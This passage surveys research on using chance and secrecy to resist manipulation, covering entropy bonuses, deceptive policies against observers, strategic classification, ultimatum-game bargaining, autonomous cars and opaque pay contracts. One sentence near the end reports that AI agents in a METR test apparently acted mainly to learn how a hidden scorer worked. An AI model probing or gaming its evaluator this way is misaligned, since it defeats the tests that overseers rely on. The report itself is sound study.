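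A rule that earns an entropy bonus therefore guards against a specific adversary, which one can write down. Ortega and Lee point out that other penalties imply other adversaries. Without any bonus, the adversary cannot lower the decision-maker's payoffs. The quadratic penalty that investors use to balance risk against return implies an adversary whose own penalty for lowering payoffs is quadratic. Choosing entropy assumes an adversary whose penalty grows exponentially, and few real ones face such a penalty. The thief in the running example faces no extra penalty for robbing the more valuable store.

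### Entropy against error, and entropy in specifications

Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues (2019), in *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games*, add an entropy bonus to games against a real opponent. Two players with opposed aims act simultaneously at each stage, and each adds the entropy of its own strategy to its payoff. They proved that such a game has a value, meaning a payoff that both sides can guarantee, as in von Neumann's theorem, even if the two players weight entropy differently. They also showed how to compute the strategies by convex optimisation. The bonus is meant mainly to protect a player against errors in its model of the environment, rather than against being watched. An equilibrium strategy is calculated from that model, which may be based on old surveillance data, and can do badly if the model is wrong. The less a player trusts its model, the more weight it should give to entropy.

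Much current work on entropy bonuses has similar aims. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a rule by trial and error, the bonus keeps the system trying actions it might otherwise abandon. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) both describe it this way, although the second concerns games between opponents. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers numerical evidence that rules trained with the bonus also cope better with noisy observations. None of this bears directly on manipulation, because noise isn't chosen to exploit the rule's weak points.

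Control improvisation is closer to the original problem. It replaces the single floor on average reward with separate requirements, because a system with a good average can still occasionally fail disastrously. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) requires that a hard constraint always hold, that a soft constraint hold with at least a set probability, and that no single course of behaviour have a probability above a cap $\rho$. All three must hold whatever the adversary does. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, 2021) replaces the cap with causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each choice given everything that has happened before it. For a drone whose choices depend only on its current state, causal entropy is the same as the weighted entropy discussed earlier.

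In their example, a regulator tests a new delivery drone by flying another drone near it. The two must never collide, and the test drone must have a probability of at least 0.8 of visiting four houses within 10 minutes. Within those limits, it should fly as unpredictably as possible so that the test doesn't favour one kind of encounter. How random it can be depends on what the regulator assumes about the new drone. If the new drone might do anything, the test drone has to keep well clear and has few routes left. If the regulator has even a rough estimate, based on data, of how often the new drone turns round, more routes become safe. The 2018 version allowed only for the first assumption, and the 2021 version allows for both.

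### Misleading the observer

An observer can learn something useful from behaviour that is partly random. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, give the example of a householder who leaves and returns at uncertain times, but whose house is still predictably empty at certain hours. They propose misleading the adversary instead of confusing it. Their adversary uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's rewards from its behaviour.

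The method keeps the linear program's visit counts and replaces entropy with a term that steers the adversary's inference. One version rewards visit counts that differ from those of the best rule, so that the adversary draws some false conclusion. Another rewards counts close to a chosen decoy pattern, so that the adversary draws a particular false conclusion. A third evens out the visits to real and decoy goals, so that both explain the behaviour equally well. For each version, Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the lost reward that is proportional to the weight on deception.

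They tested the method on a simulated network with five machines, some real and some decoys, in which the adversary attacks the machine it believes to be real. All three versions misled the adversary while keeping at least 98 per cent of the best reward. They lost far less reward than the drones did under maximum entropy, though decoys in this simulation earn only 1 per cent as much as real machines, so changing their behaviour loses very little. The first version's results were erratic. With one real machine and four decoys, an adversary using a neural network picked the real machine in all 100 runs when the weight on deception was 0.3 or less, and in none at 0.4. At 0.9 it picked the real machine in 42 runs, about twice as many as with random guessing. A larger weight is therefore not always safer, and a system that relies on this method needs to be tested at the particular weight it uses.

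In *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) train a system to be hard to predict by penalising the accuracy of a predictor. After each episode of training, they fit a small decision tree to part of the system's record of situations and actions, and test it on the rest. If $A$ is the share of actions that the tree predicts correctly and $R$ is 1 for success at the task and −1 for failure, the system's final reward is

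$$(1-\lambda)R + \lambda(1-2A),$$

multiplied by the time left on the clock. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on being unpredictable.

One test used a grid on which an observer dropped obstacles in the system's likely path. The share of episodes that were both successful and hard to predict was highest near $\lambda = 0.8$. In the other test, a "minnow" had to cross an arena without being caught by a "shark" of equal speed, and $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the best combination of success and unpredictability. An ordinary minnow swam fairly directly across. The minnow trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ first moved towards the shark, then curved away and slipped past along the edge. Larger values of $\lambda$ made the systems erratic and more likely to fail.

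Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the trained minnow was harder to predict only because it was more random. They added noise to the ordinary minnow's actions until its entropy matched the trained minnow's, and it was still easier to predict. Among systems trained with the same $\lambda$, entropy and unpredictability were almost uncorrelated. This is the best evidence in this line of work that entropy and unpredictability can vary independently. The scoring may have contributed somewhat to the result, because a prediction in the shark game counted as correct if it fell within a fixed margin of the true action, and small random movements stay within that margin.

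Both deceptive methods depend on the observer's limits. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the decision trees had at most seven levels and that the opponents never adapted. A deterministic rule can defeat a shallow tree and still be perfectly predictable to anyone with a better model. The adversary in the network simulation does not consider that the behaviour it sees might be deceptive. Paruchuri and colleagues assume an adversary who already knows the rule. A misleading pattern offers no protection against that adversary, so the defence depends entirely on keeping the random draw secret.

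### Entropy does not measure harm

Entropy does not depend on what each store is worth, which is why a guard who chooses by fair coin loses 1.5 a night to an informed thief, while a fixed guard loses only 1. A floor on reward limits the loss only if it happens to be set at the right level. The table uses the same measure of reward as before.

| Floor, as a share of the best reward | Probability of guarding A | Entropy in bits | Nightly loss to an informed thief |
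|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 83% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 67% | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

Lowering the quality floor first reduces the loss, then increases it steeply. The entropy program does not identify the turning point, so the floor has to be chosen by another method.

Villacorta and Pelta (2011), in *Theoretical Analysis of Expected Payoff in an Adversarial Domain*, found the same pattern in a game with 20 actions. The adversary watches how often the system takes each action and guesses accordingly, and a correct guess wipes out the system's payoff for that round. The system picks at random among its $k$ best actions. If the best action pays 1 and each further one pays $\alpha$ less than the one before, the average payoff per round is

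$$\frac{k-1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{\alpha(k-1)}{2}\right).$$

When $\alpha$ is 0.001, the actions are nearly equal, and the system should use all 20. When $\alpha$ is 0.05, it does best with six, earning 0.73 a round compared with 0.50 if it uses all 20.

Entropy can mislead even when every target is worth the same. It reflects how many yes-or-no questions an observer must ask to identify the choice, but many adversaries get only one guess. Suppose a drone takes one route half the time and otherwise picks evenly among 32 others. Its entropy is 3.5 bits, higher than the 3 bits of a drone that picks evenly among eight routes. An ambusher who waits on the likeliest route catches the first drone half the time but the second only one time in eight. *Reactive Control Improvisation* addresses this problem directly with its cap on the probability of any single behaviour.

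Paruchuri and colleagues can reply that they recommend entropy for defenders who cannot say what the adversary might do or how much harm it would cause, not as a measure of that harm. Such a defender would have to invent the numbers needed to calculate a mixture. Their methods can also use partial knowledge. If the adversary cannot strike in some state, BRLP can drop the randomness requirement there. BRLP can also mix in a rule that isn't uniform. If the store owner used the three-to-one mixture in place of the coin, the robot would guard A with a probability between 3/4 and 1 whatever the floor, so the owner would never lose more than 1 a night.

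That is a good answer for the drone operator, but the store owner could follow the advice only because he already knew what each store was worth. With those two figures, he could have calculated the three-to-one mixture directly, without an entropy program.

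## Using chance to make manipulation unprofitable

Unlike the thief in the two-store example, many manipulators have something to lose. An unqualified applicant must pay for the extra test points that would get her in, and a negotiator who makes a greedy offer may lose the fair deal he could have had. A designer can choose odds that make manipulation unprofitable for people like these.

A decision rule should use just enough chance that nobody can expect to gain by manipulating it. Using more makes decisions worse for no benefit. The odds can be public, as long as people have to act before they learn the result of the draw.

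### Accepting some unqualified people

In an example from Braverman and Garg, half the population has a feature equal to 1 and the other half has a feature equal to 2. Only people with a 2 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and a person with a 1 can change it to a 2 for 0.5. The Jury, which publishes the acceptance rule, cannot tell a changed 2 from a real one.

A deterministic Jury can accept everyone, reject everyone or accept only people who show a 2. Under the third rule, an unqualified person loses 0.5 by showing a 2 but gains 1 from being accepted, so everyone shows a 2 and is accepted. All three rules classify exactly half the population correctly.

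Suppose the Jury instead accepts every 2 and accepts each 1 with probability 0.5. An unqualified person who changes her 1 to a 2, at a cost of 0.5, now raises her chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 1, so her gain equals the cost. Braverman and Garg assume that people change their features only when the gain exceeds the cost, so she keeps her 1. The Jury is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, or 75 per cent of the population. Accepting only 2s would be right every time if nobody faked a feature, so the randomised rule is 25 points less accurate in that case, but it is 25 points more accurate once people respond to the rule.

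The same reasoning works for any manipulation cost $c$ between 0 and 1. If the Jury accepts 2s with probability $f_2$ and 1s with probability $f_1$, and nobody fakes, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f_1) = \frac{1 + (f_2 - f_1)}{2}.$$

The Jury's accuracy rises with the gap between the two probabilities, but a gap wider than $c$ makes faking worthwhile. The best accuracy is therefore $(1+c)/2$, which is 55 per cent when faking costs 0.1 and 95 per cent when it costs 0.9. When faking costs 1 or more, the Jury needs no randomness because nobody would fake anyway.

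Accuracy depends only on the gap between the acceptance probabilities for 1s and 2s. The Jury could reject every 1 and accept 2s with probability $c$ and be right just as often, but all its mistakes would then be rejections of qualified people.

A Jury that sets the gap at exactly $c$ relies heavily on its estimate of $c$. If it sets the gap at 0.5 but faking costs only 0.4, every unqualified person fakes and accuracy falls from 75 to 50 per cent. A gap of 0.4 would have prevented the faking and kept accuracy at 70 per cent.

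The example needs randomness because the scale stops at 2. With a longer scale, the Jury could demand a feature too hard to fake, which is the usual remedy for a deterministic rule. Braverman and Garg compare this to judging people's intelligence by the number of books in their study. As books get cheaper, the judge has to demand more of them, until they no longer fit in the study.

### How steeply the odds can rise

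Braverman and Garg's main theorem extends the idea to features with many values. It concerns what they call efficiency, which is accuracy minus the amount that qualified people spend on manipulation. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of accepting someone with feature $x$, and $c(x,x')$ the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$. They prove that some rule with the highest possible efficiency satisfies

$$f(x') - f(x) \le c(x,x') \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } x'.$$

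The probability of acceptance never rises between two features by more than the cost of moving between them, so everyone keeps their true feature.

The proof takes any published rule and calculates each person's net payoff from responding to it, which is their chance of acceptance minus the money they spend. The Jury then accepts each person with a probability equal to that payoff. Nobody can do better by manipulating. Qualified people lose some chance of acceptance, but no more than they save in costs. Unqualified people get in no more often than before, which can only help accuracy.

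The theorem requires that no change has a negative cost, that moving to a less qualified feature is free, and that a direct change never costs more than the same change made in steps. People with higher features must also be at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower ones. The model has a single feature, gives everyone the same costs, and assumes that manipulation leaves true ability unchanged. Where costs differ, a slope that deters everyone has to be set for the person with the lowest cost of faking. Letting applicants try again after an unlucky draw also changes the calculation. So does a Jury that acts on its incentive to abandon its odds once everyone has shown their true features.

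In the earlier example with scores from 1 to 100, randomising makes the Jury's rule more efficient but less accurate. The fixed cutoff of 52 made no mistakes, but applicants with the two lowest qualifying scores, 50 and 51, had to buy points at a third each to reach it. With one applicant at each score, they spend 1 in total, which reduces efficiency as much as one mistake would. Suppose instead that the Jury rejects everyone up to 48, accepts a 49 with probability 1/3 and a 50 with probability 2/3, and accepts everyone from 51 upwards. No applicant then gains by buying points, so nobody spends anything, and the Jury makes two-thirds of a mistake on average. A Jury that cared only about accuracy would keep the fixed cutoff, and Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails if applicants' spending counts for less than mistakes.

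Another example in the paper uses chance to raise accuracy, but imposes costs on applicants. A third of people have each of the features 1, 2 and 3, and those with 2 or 3 are qualified. Moving between 1 and 2 is free, while reaching 3 from either costs 0.9. The Jury accepts every 3, no 2s, and a tenth of the 1s. People at 2 move to 3, while people at 1 stay put because moving to 3 would raise their chance of acceptance by only 0.9, which is no more than the cost. The Jury is right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for any rule under which a higher feature never lowers the chance of acceptance. But a third of the population incurs a cost of 0.9 each, which reduces efficiency to 67 per cent, the same as if the Jury accepted everyone. The result is also fragile, because a person at 2 nets 0.1 by moving to 3 and could net the same amount by moving to 1 for free.

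### Choosing a test at random

In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) allow any number of features and any family of classifiers. The designer assigns each classifier in the family a probability and draws a classifier at random for each person. People know the probabilities but not which classifier they will face, so they change their features only if this raises their chance of acceptance enough to make the change worthwhile.

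The best randomised rule is at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, because a randomised rule can choose the best single classifier with probability 1. A badly chosen randomised rule can still be less accurate, as the fair coin was for the store owner.

Geary and Gouk also prove that randomising does strictly better than any single classifier under two conditions. The best single classifier must still make mistakes after people respond to it, and at least two classifiers must tie for best, with no change of features that is a best response to both. In their proof, a fair coin toss decides which of these two classifiers is used. Someone who games one hasn't gamed the other, so the other makes fewer mistakes than it would if people had prepared for it.

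Suppose a college can use either of two tests, and each applicant values a place at 1. Half the applicants are qualified and pass both tests. An unqualified applicant can fake a pass on either one with effort equivalent to 0.6. If the college always uses the first test, every unqualified applicant fakes it and the college is right half the time. If it announces that it will choose the test by coin toss after applicants have prepared, faking one test still takes effort of 0.6 but raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. Faking both takes effort of 1.2, which is more than a place is worth. Unqualified applicants therefore fake neither test, and the college makes no mistakes.

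Requiring applicants to pass both tests would work equally well, though, and that rule is deterministic. Geary and Gouk's theorem compares the randomised rule only with single classifiers from the designer's original family. If that family includes "pass both", the best deterministic classifier makes no mistakes and the first condition fails. In this case, the coin saves the college the expense of giving every applicant a second test.

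Another weakness of the proof of strict improvement is its assumption that people's best response to a classifier is whatever makes it wrong most often. This holds when only unqualified people manipulate. But if a qualified applicant with a true score of 50 inflates her score by two points to clear a cutoff of 52, she corrects a mistake the classifier would otherwise have made, and random draws that discourage her could make the results worse. The guarantee that the best randomised rule is never worse doesn't depend on this assumption.

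In practice, a designer has to learn the odds from data. Geary and Gouk show that a learned randomised classifier's error approaches the best possible error at the same rate as a deterministic classifier's, so randomising shouldn't require much more data. These results are all mathematical, and the paper doesn't test them on real applicants.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Bargaining raises the same problem when one side knows how the other will respond. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 10 dollars, and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. A proposer who cares only about money will offer 1 dollar if he knows the responder will accept anything, and 5 if he knows she will refuse anything less. But people can honestly disagree about what is fair, and if the proposer believes that 4 is the right offer, a responder who insists on 5 leaves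 both of them with nothing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In his example, two parties get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they don't cooperate at all. A party that thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal of 9 for itself and 14 for the other, because accepting would invite more such demands. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other party then gains nothing by insisting on its own view of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later turned this principle into a formal definition.

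The 2013 proposal didn't involve chance, but a reader suggested in a comment that you accept with probability 0.8 when the other party demands 13 and leaves you 11. The other party, who gets 8 if you refuse, then expects $0.8 \times 13 + 0.2 \times 8 = 12$, the same as from an equal split.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, sets out a full rule of this kind. If the responder thinks 5 is fair and receives a lower offer $q$, the proposer is trying to keep $10-q$. Accepting with probability $5/(10-q)$ would give him exactly 5 on average. Yudkowsky's rule makes the probability slightly smaller:

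$$p(q) = \left(\frac{5}{10-q}\right)^{1.01}.$$

The responder accepts an offer of 4 with probability just under 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the proposer would have no reason to prefer the fair offer, and a proposer with even a slight wish to see the responder do badly would offer 4.

The table compares this rule with an experiment on people that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Rule: chance of accepting | Rule: proposer expects | Rule: responder expects | People who accepted | Proposer's average from people |
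|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 3.33 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 2.14 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 1.24 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 0.55 | 20% | 1.80 |

This deterrent leaves the responder with an average of 3.33 from an offer of 4, so she loses 0.67 compared with always accepting it. Some waste of this kind may be unavoidable. Yudkowsky suggested the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to misstate their preferences.

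A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay on Yudkowsky's rule, objects that flatly refusing anything below half gives a calculating proposer the same incentive. This is correct, and such a proposer offers 5 under either rule. But if an offer of 4 arrives through a mistake or an honest disagreement, the responder gets nothing under flat refusal and 3.33 on average under the random rule. The case for randomising therefore depends on how often low offers are innocent.

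The random rule's narrow margin is a weakness when some responders are softer than others. A proposer who offers 4 loses only a cent on average, so even a few softer responders can make low offers profitable. Yudkowsky gives an example where most responders accept an offer of 3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer an average of 4.90, while a few "doves" accept it with probability 0.9, which gives him 6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer does better by offering 3 than by offering 5. Refusing low offers more often would restore the incentive to offer 5, but responders would lose more whenever a low offer was honest.

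People in the experiment refused offers of 3 or less much more often than the rule requires. On average, a proposer lost heavily by offering 3 but hardly anything by offering 4. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking accepted 92 per cent of offers of 4, so a proposer facing only them would have earned 5.52 by offering 4 and 4.95 by offering 5. Responders also accept 2 far more often when they know that the experimenter has stopped the proposer from offering more. That fits the idea that people refuse in order to discourage low offers, since a refusal can't discourage an offer that the proposer didn't choose. But these acceptance rates are averages across many people, so they don't show that any individual was randomising.

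*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his manager before a performance review that his probability of staying would be 100 per cent after a top rating, 90 per cent after an average one, 70 per cent after a below-average one and 50 per cent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. He worked in financial risk analysis, and one reader warned that the same announcement would destroy trust in most workplaces. Another reader pointed out that a proposer who has already fixed his offer can ignore the responder's stated odds of refusing. The responder must then decide whether refusing is still worth the money she would lose.

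### Threats that leave something to chance

In all these cases, chance divides something that comes only in whole units. A college can't admit half an applicant and a responder can't half refuse, but the college can admit, and the responder can refuse, with probability one half. The economist Thomas Schelling applied this idea to threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a threat is far too large for the dispute, a party can scale it down by carrying it out only with some probability.

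Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance, in which one side takes a step that could lead to war through accident or escalation. Few people would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. A threat to raise the risk of war slightly is easier to believe, because the government never has to decide to start the war. A responder who rolls a die is in a weaker position, because she can still change her mind after the roll.

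### Cars that always give way

Crossing in front of a human driver is a game of chicken, because the driver might not stop and the penalty for a collision is very large. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how driverless cars change this. The cars avoid risk by design, so the model suggests that pedestrians could cross with impunity and that the cars would make slow progress in cities, according to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball's university at the time. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050 for this reason. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his qualification that pedestrians can take advantage of this only if they can tell which cars are driverless, so uncertainty may keep them cautious while both kinds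 share the road.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, point out that a car that always stops would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian took advantage of it. They cite a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may do so. These three studies date from 2017 to 2019, before driverless taxis were familiar in any large city, so they are weak evidence of how people treat such cars once they are used to them.

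How often would a car have to keep going to deter pedestrians? Suppose a pedestrian gains $T$ by crossing first and loses $D$ if the car doesn't stop. If the car keeps going with probability $p$, stepping out doesn't pay when

$$pD \ge (1-p)T, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{T}{T+D}.$$

If being hit is a million times as bad as waiting a few seconds, a chance of about one in a million of being hit is enough to make waiting the better choice. If pedestrians knew the odds and acted on them, they would all wait, and the car would never hit anyone.

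Real streets also contain children, drunk people and people looking at their phones. If a fleet met ten million such people in its path, a one-in-a-million rule would make it deliberately drive at about ten of them. Camara and Fox call this solution undesirable and unethical, and note that a court might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated.

Some risk of collision is hard to avoid in models where a collision is the only penalty. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, model a car and a pedestrian who approach the same point, each choosing a slow or fast speed every turn and able to signal only by moving. Fox and colleagues find that optimal behaviour for both sides must include some probability of a collision. In the simplest one-turn version of chicken, where giving way is worth 0, each side goes first with probability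 $T/(T+D)$, and the probability of a collision is the square of that. Both sides take risks because neither has committed to its odds in advance.

The researchers also tried to measure how people weigh time against collisions, and the results depended heavily on the setting. When pairs of volunteers walked towards each other in a laboratory, their behaviour implied that a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds. In virtual reality, with a simulated car, their behaviour implied that almost no amount of time saved was worth a collision. If stepping out saves one second, the car would have to keep going a quarter of the time based on the laboratory figure, but almost never based on the virtual-reality figure. Camara and Fox regard the virtual-reality results as more realistic, since the laboratory volunteers knew they were safe and seem to have treated the task as a competition.

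### Smaller penalties

The formula also shows that a designer can replace a rare collision with a milder penalty applied more often. A penalty only as large as the time gained would need a probability of one half. Camara and Fox discuss sounding the horn, spraying water at people who deliberately block the car, and driving uncomfortably close to them. They have put the most work into the last of these, using recorded encounters to estimate how unpleasant people find a vehicle at different distances and speeds. This method is risky because the discomfort is greatest where the pedestrian depends on the car to brake, so an error there could cause the collision that the method is meant to replace. Camara and Fox leave larger experiments with a real vehicle to future work. They also report that it is unclear whether inflicting even small harms on the public is legal, a question that the UK Law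 Commission has considered.

A penalty doesn't have to depend on chance if the designer can make it as small as necessary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested a small penalty that applied every time in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*. Online volunteers steered a car towards a one-lane bridge while a computer-controlled car approached from the other side. Each volunteer earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, but the computer's car would back off if a volunteer drove at it.

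In the control group, the computer's car always gave way. In the other group, if a volunteer forced the car back, it drove onto the bridge in the next round and blocked the way for 18 seconds, leaving the volunteer with no more than about 2 cents. It went back to cooperating after a round without bullying. Cooper and colleagues had chosen this behaviour by capping the volunteer's reward and then maximising the car's own, so the car delayed itself no more than was needed to enforce the cap.

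About 15 per cent of volunteers in each group never bullied the car. Of the rest, all 16 in the control group bullied it more than once, compared with 17 of 31 in the group that faced the penalty. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0016$). One volunteer in the control group wrote of simply acting out of self-interest, since the other car was "completely submissive".

The penalty came more often than was needed to make bullying unprofitable. In the simplified game that Cooper and colleagues used to design it, crossing first is worth about 2 cents more than waiting, while a blocked round costs at least 8 cents. A one-in-four chance of being blocked would therefore have removed the profit on average. Yet over half of the volunteers who bullied the car once did so again, even though the penalty followed every time. They had to discover the rule by playing, and would probably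 have taken longer to notice a penalty that came only one time in four.

The car also sounded its horn when a volunteer bullied it and throughout each punishing round, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay. Cooper and colleagues found informally that, without the horn, volunteers didn't understand why the car was blocking them.

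## Keeping the rule fixed but hidden

Unlike a system that randomises, a system that keeps its rule secret can apply its best rule every time, because the adversary is already uncertain about what the rule is.

Suppose a college uses the test with scores from 1 to 100, and applicants are qualified at 50 or above. The public cutoff of 52 made some qualified applicants buy points. If applicants know too little to try buying points, a secret cutoff of 50 also makes no mistakes, and nobody spends anything. The store owner benefits from secrecy too, because if the thief knows nothing, always guarding A loses less than the three-to-one mixture.

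### How long a secret lasts

With a fixed guard, the nightly loss rises from 0.5 to 1 once the thief works out the rule. If the thief knows it on a share $s$ of nights, the average loss is $0.5(1-s) + s$, which is less than the mixture's 0.75 only when $s$ is below one half. The owner should therefore rely on secrecy only if he expects it to last for more than half the nights.

The mixture also depends on a secret, the realised draw, but the owner draws again every night. A thief who has seen a fixed robot guard at A ten nights running can be fairly sure it will be there on the eleventh. Against the mixture, he can learn only the odds by watching, and he can't profit from knowing them.

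Hardt and colleagues warned in their original work on strategic classification that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer how it works from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit score whose secret formula campaigners tried to reverse-engineer from data donated by the public. Secrecy can also give an adversary a reason to investigate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a test seemed to be acting mainly to learn how a hidden scorer worked.

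### Keeping workers unsure which task will pay

Examiners have long kept their questions secret for this reason. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service shouldn't know which part of the syllabus the examiners would test, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer and colleagues cite him and more recent cases. For example, a magazine ranking published the weight it gave to students' median test scores and to graduate employment, so some American law schools cut their full-time intake to raise their scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

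In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker dislikes an extra unit of effort on one task $\lambda$ times as much as on the other, and only he knows which task he dislikes more. The employer can't see his effort, only a noisy measure of the results on each task, and she pays him a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. She also wants balance, so a unit of the smaller effort is worth $\delta$ times as much to her as a unit of the larger.

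If she openly pays the same rate for both tasks, he does only the easier one. He would be willing to do both if she paid $\lambda$ times as much for the harder task, but she doesn't know which task that is. If she offered him two contracts, each paying more for a different task, he would pick the one that pays more for the task he finds easier and neglect the other task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent contracts of this kind can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

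The employer can instead commit to a fair coin toss that decides which task earns a rate $\beta$ and which earns a lower rate $k\beta$. The worker doesn't learn the result until he has done the work. If he has put everything into one task, his pay depends heavily on luck, so a worker who dislikes risk insures himself by evening out his efforts. When he works on both tasks, the gap between his efforts is

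$$e_{\text{cheap}} - e_{\text{dear}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where $r$ measures his aversion to risk. Suppose that $\lambda = 1.2$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, so that only the task the coin picks earns anything. A worker with $r = 4$ puts 55 per cent of his effort into the cheaper task, and one with $r = 1$ puts in 71 per cent. When $r$ is below about 0.4, the risk bothers the worker so little that he does only the cheaper task.

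The employer has to pay the worker more to accept this risk. Some of the risk comes from the coin toss, and the rest comes from basing his pay mainly on one noisy measure rather than on two, whose errors would partly cancel out. For any opaque scheme, there is a transparent one that gets the same total effort with less risk to the worker, so opacity is worthwhile only if the employer gains enough from a better balance of effort.

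A transparent contract is therefore better for the employer if she knows which task the worker finds easier, if he finds them equally hard, if he is too tolerant of risk to respond to a hidden rule, or if she cares too little about balance ($\delta \le \lambda$). If she cares enough about balance, an opaque contract is better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very averse to risk and the measures are accurate. It is also better when the errors in the two measures are tiny or almost always move together. At the extremes of these cases, an opaque contract serves the employer nearly as well as knowing which task he finds easier.

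The result depends on limiting pay to simple linear formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated transparent contract could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost to the employer. They exclude such contracts because they are hard to describe and understand. That exclusion is reasonable for most workplaces, but less so for a contract between two large companies.

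The coin's odds are also public, so the main version of this rule is randomised rather than hidden. Two variants are closer to secrecy. If the employer secretly picks the weights while the worker is choosing his efforts, the outcome is the same as with the coin. If she picks them after seeing his results, she does at least as well, because a task he has neglected becomes more likely to earn the higher rate. In every version, the worker must be unsure of the weights whenever he chooses his efforts. An employer who used the same secret weights every year would lose the benefit once workers compared their pay.

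### The price of opacity

Secrecy can also mislead the people a decision-maker wants to accept. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of a hidden classifier, minus the error rate when they respond to the actual classifier. When the price is positive, publishing the rule would make the decision-maker more accurate.

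Suppose each extra point costs applicants a tenth of what a place is worth, instead of a third. The lowest public cutoff that keeps out everyone below 50 is then 59, and qualified applicants from 50 to 58 buy the points they need to reach it. With one applicant at each score, the college makes no mistakes.

If the college keeps its cutoff of 59 secret, applicants might believe that it is 58. They are wrong about only one score in a hundred, but those from 50 to 57 buy just enough points to reach 58, the one at 58 buys none, and the college rejects all nine. Guessing too high does less harm. If they all think the cutoff is 60, most of them buy one point more than they need and still get in. Only the applicant at 50 gives up, because she thinks a place would cost as much as it is worth.

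A small error in estimating the cutoff can affect many people because applicants who respond to a cutoff do only enough to meet it. The model assumes that they treat their estimate as exact, so nobody aims higher for safety. Under that assumption, hiding a classifier can reduce but not increase the number of people it accepts, since anyone who gets in by guessing the rule could also have got in by knowing it.

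Let $E$ be the share of people whom the classifier would accept if it were public but rejects when it is hidden. If $E_q$ of them are qualified and $E_u$ are not, secrecy adds $E_q$ to the error rate and removes $E_u$, so

$$\text{price of opacity} = E_q - E_u = E - 2E_u .$$

The public rule misclassifies every unqualified person in $E$, so $E_u$ can't exceed that rule's error rate, and the price is positive whenever $E$ is more than twice that rate. The cutoff of 59 makes no mistakes when it is public, so hiding it can only add mistakes. Hiding a lenient cutoff can help. If the college published a cutoff of 50, unqualified applicants just below it would buy their way in. Hiding it can keep some of them out without excluding qualified applicants, who are already above it.

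The researchers first tested the idea on simulated people, each with a single score. Each person saw between 4 and 4,096 examples of other people's scores and results, and estimated the classifier from them. With only four examples, the price of opacity was about 0.5, meaning that secrecy added 50 percentage points to the error rate. It levelled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100 examples, although by then people's estimates were almost exactly right. In another simulation, whose population came from two overlapping groups, the price stayed clearly negative however many examples people saw.

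They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The classifier used six features that borrowers could change, such as their use of bank cards. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error by about 9 percentage points when borrowers saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the hidden classifier rejected about half of the creditworthy borrowers it would have approved had they known the rule.

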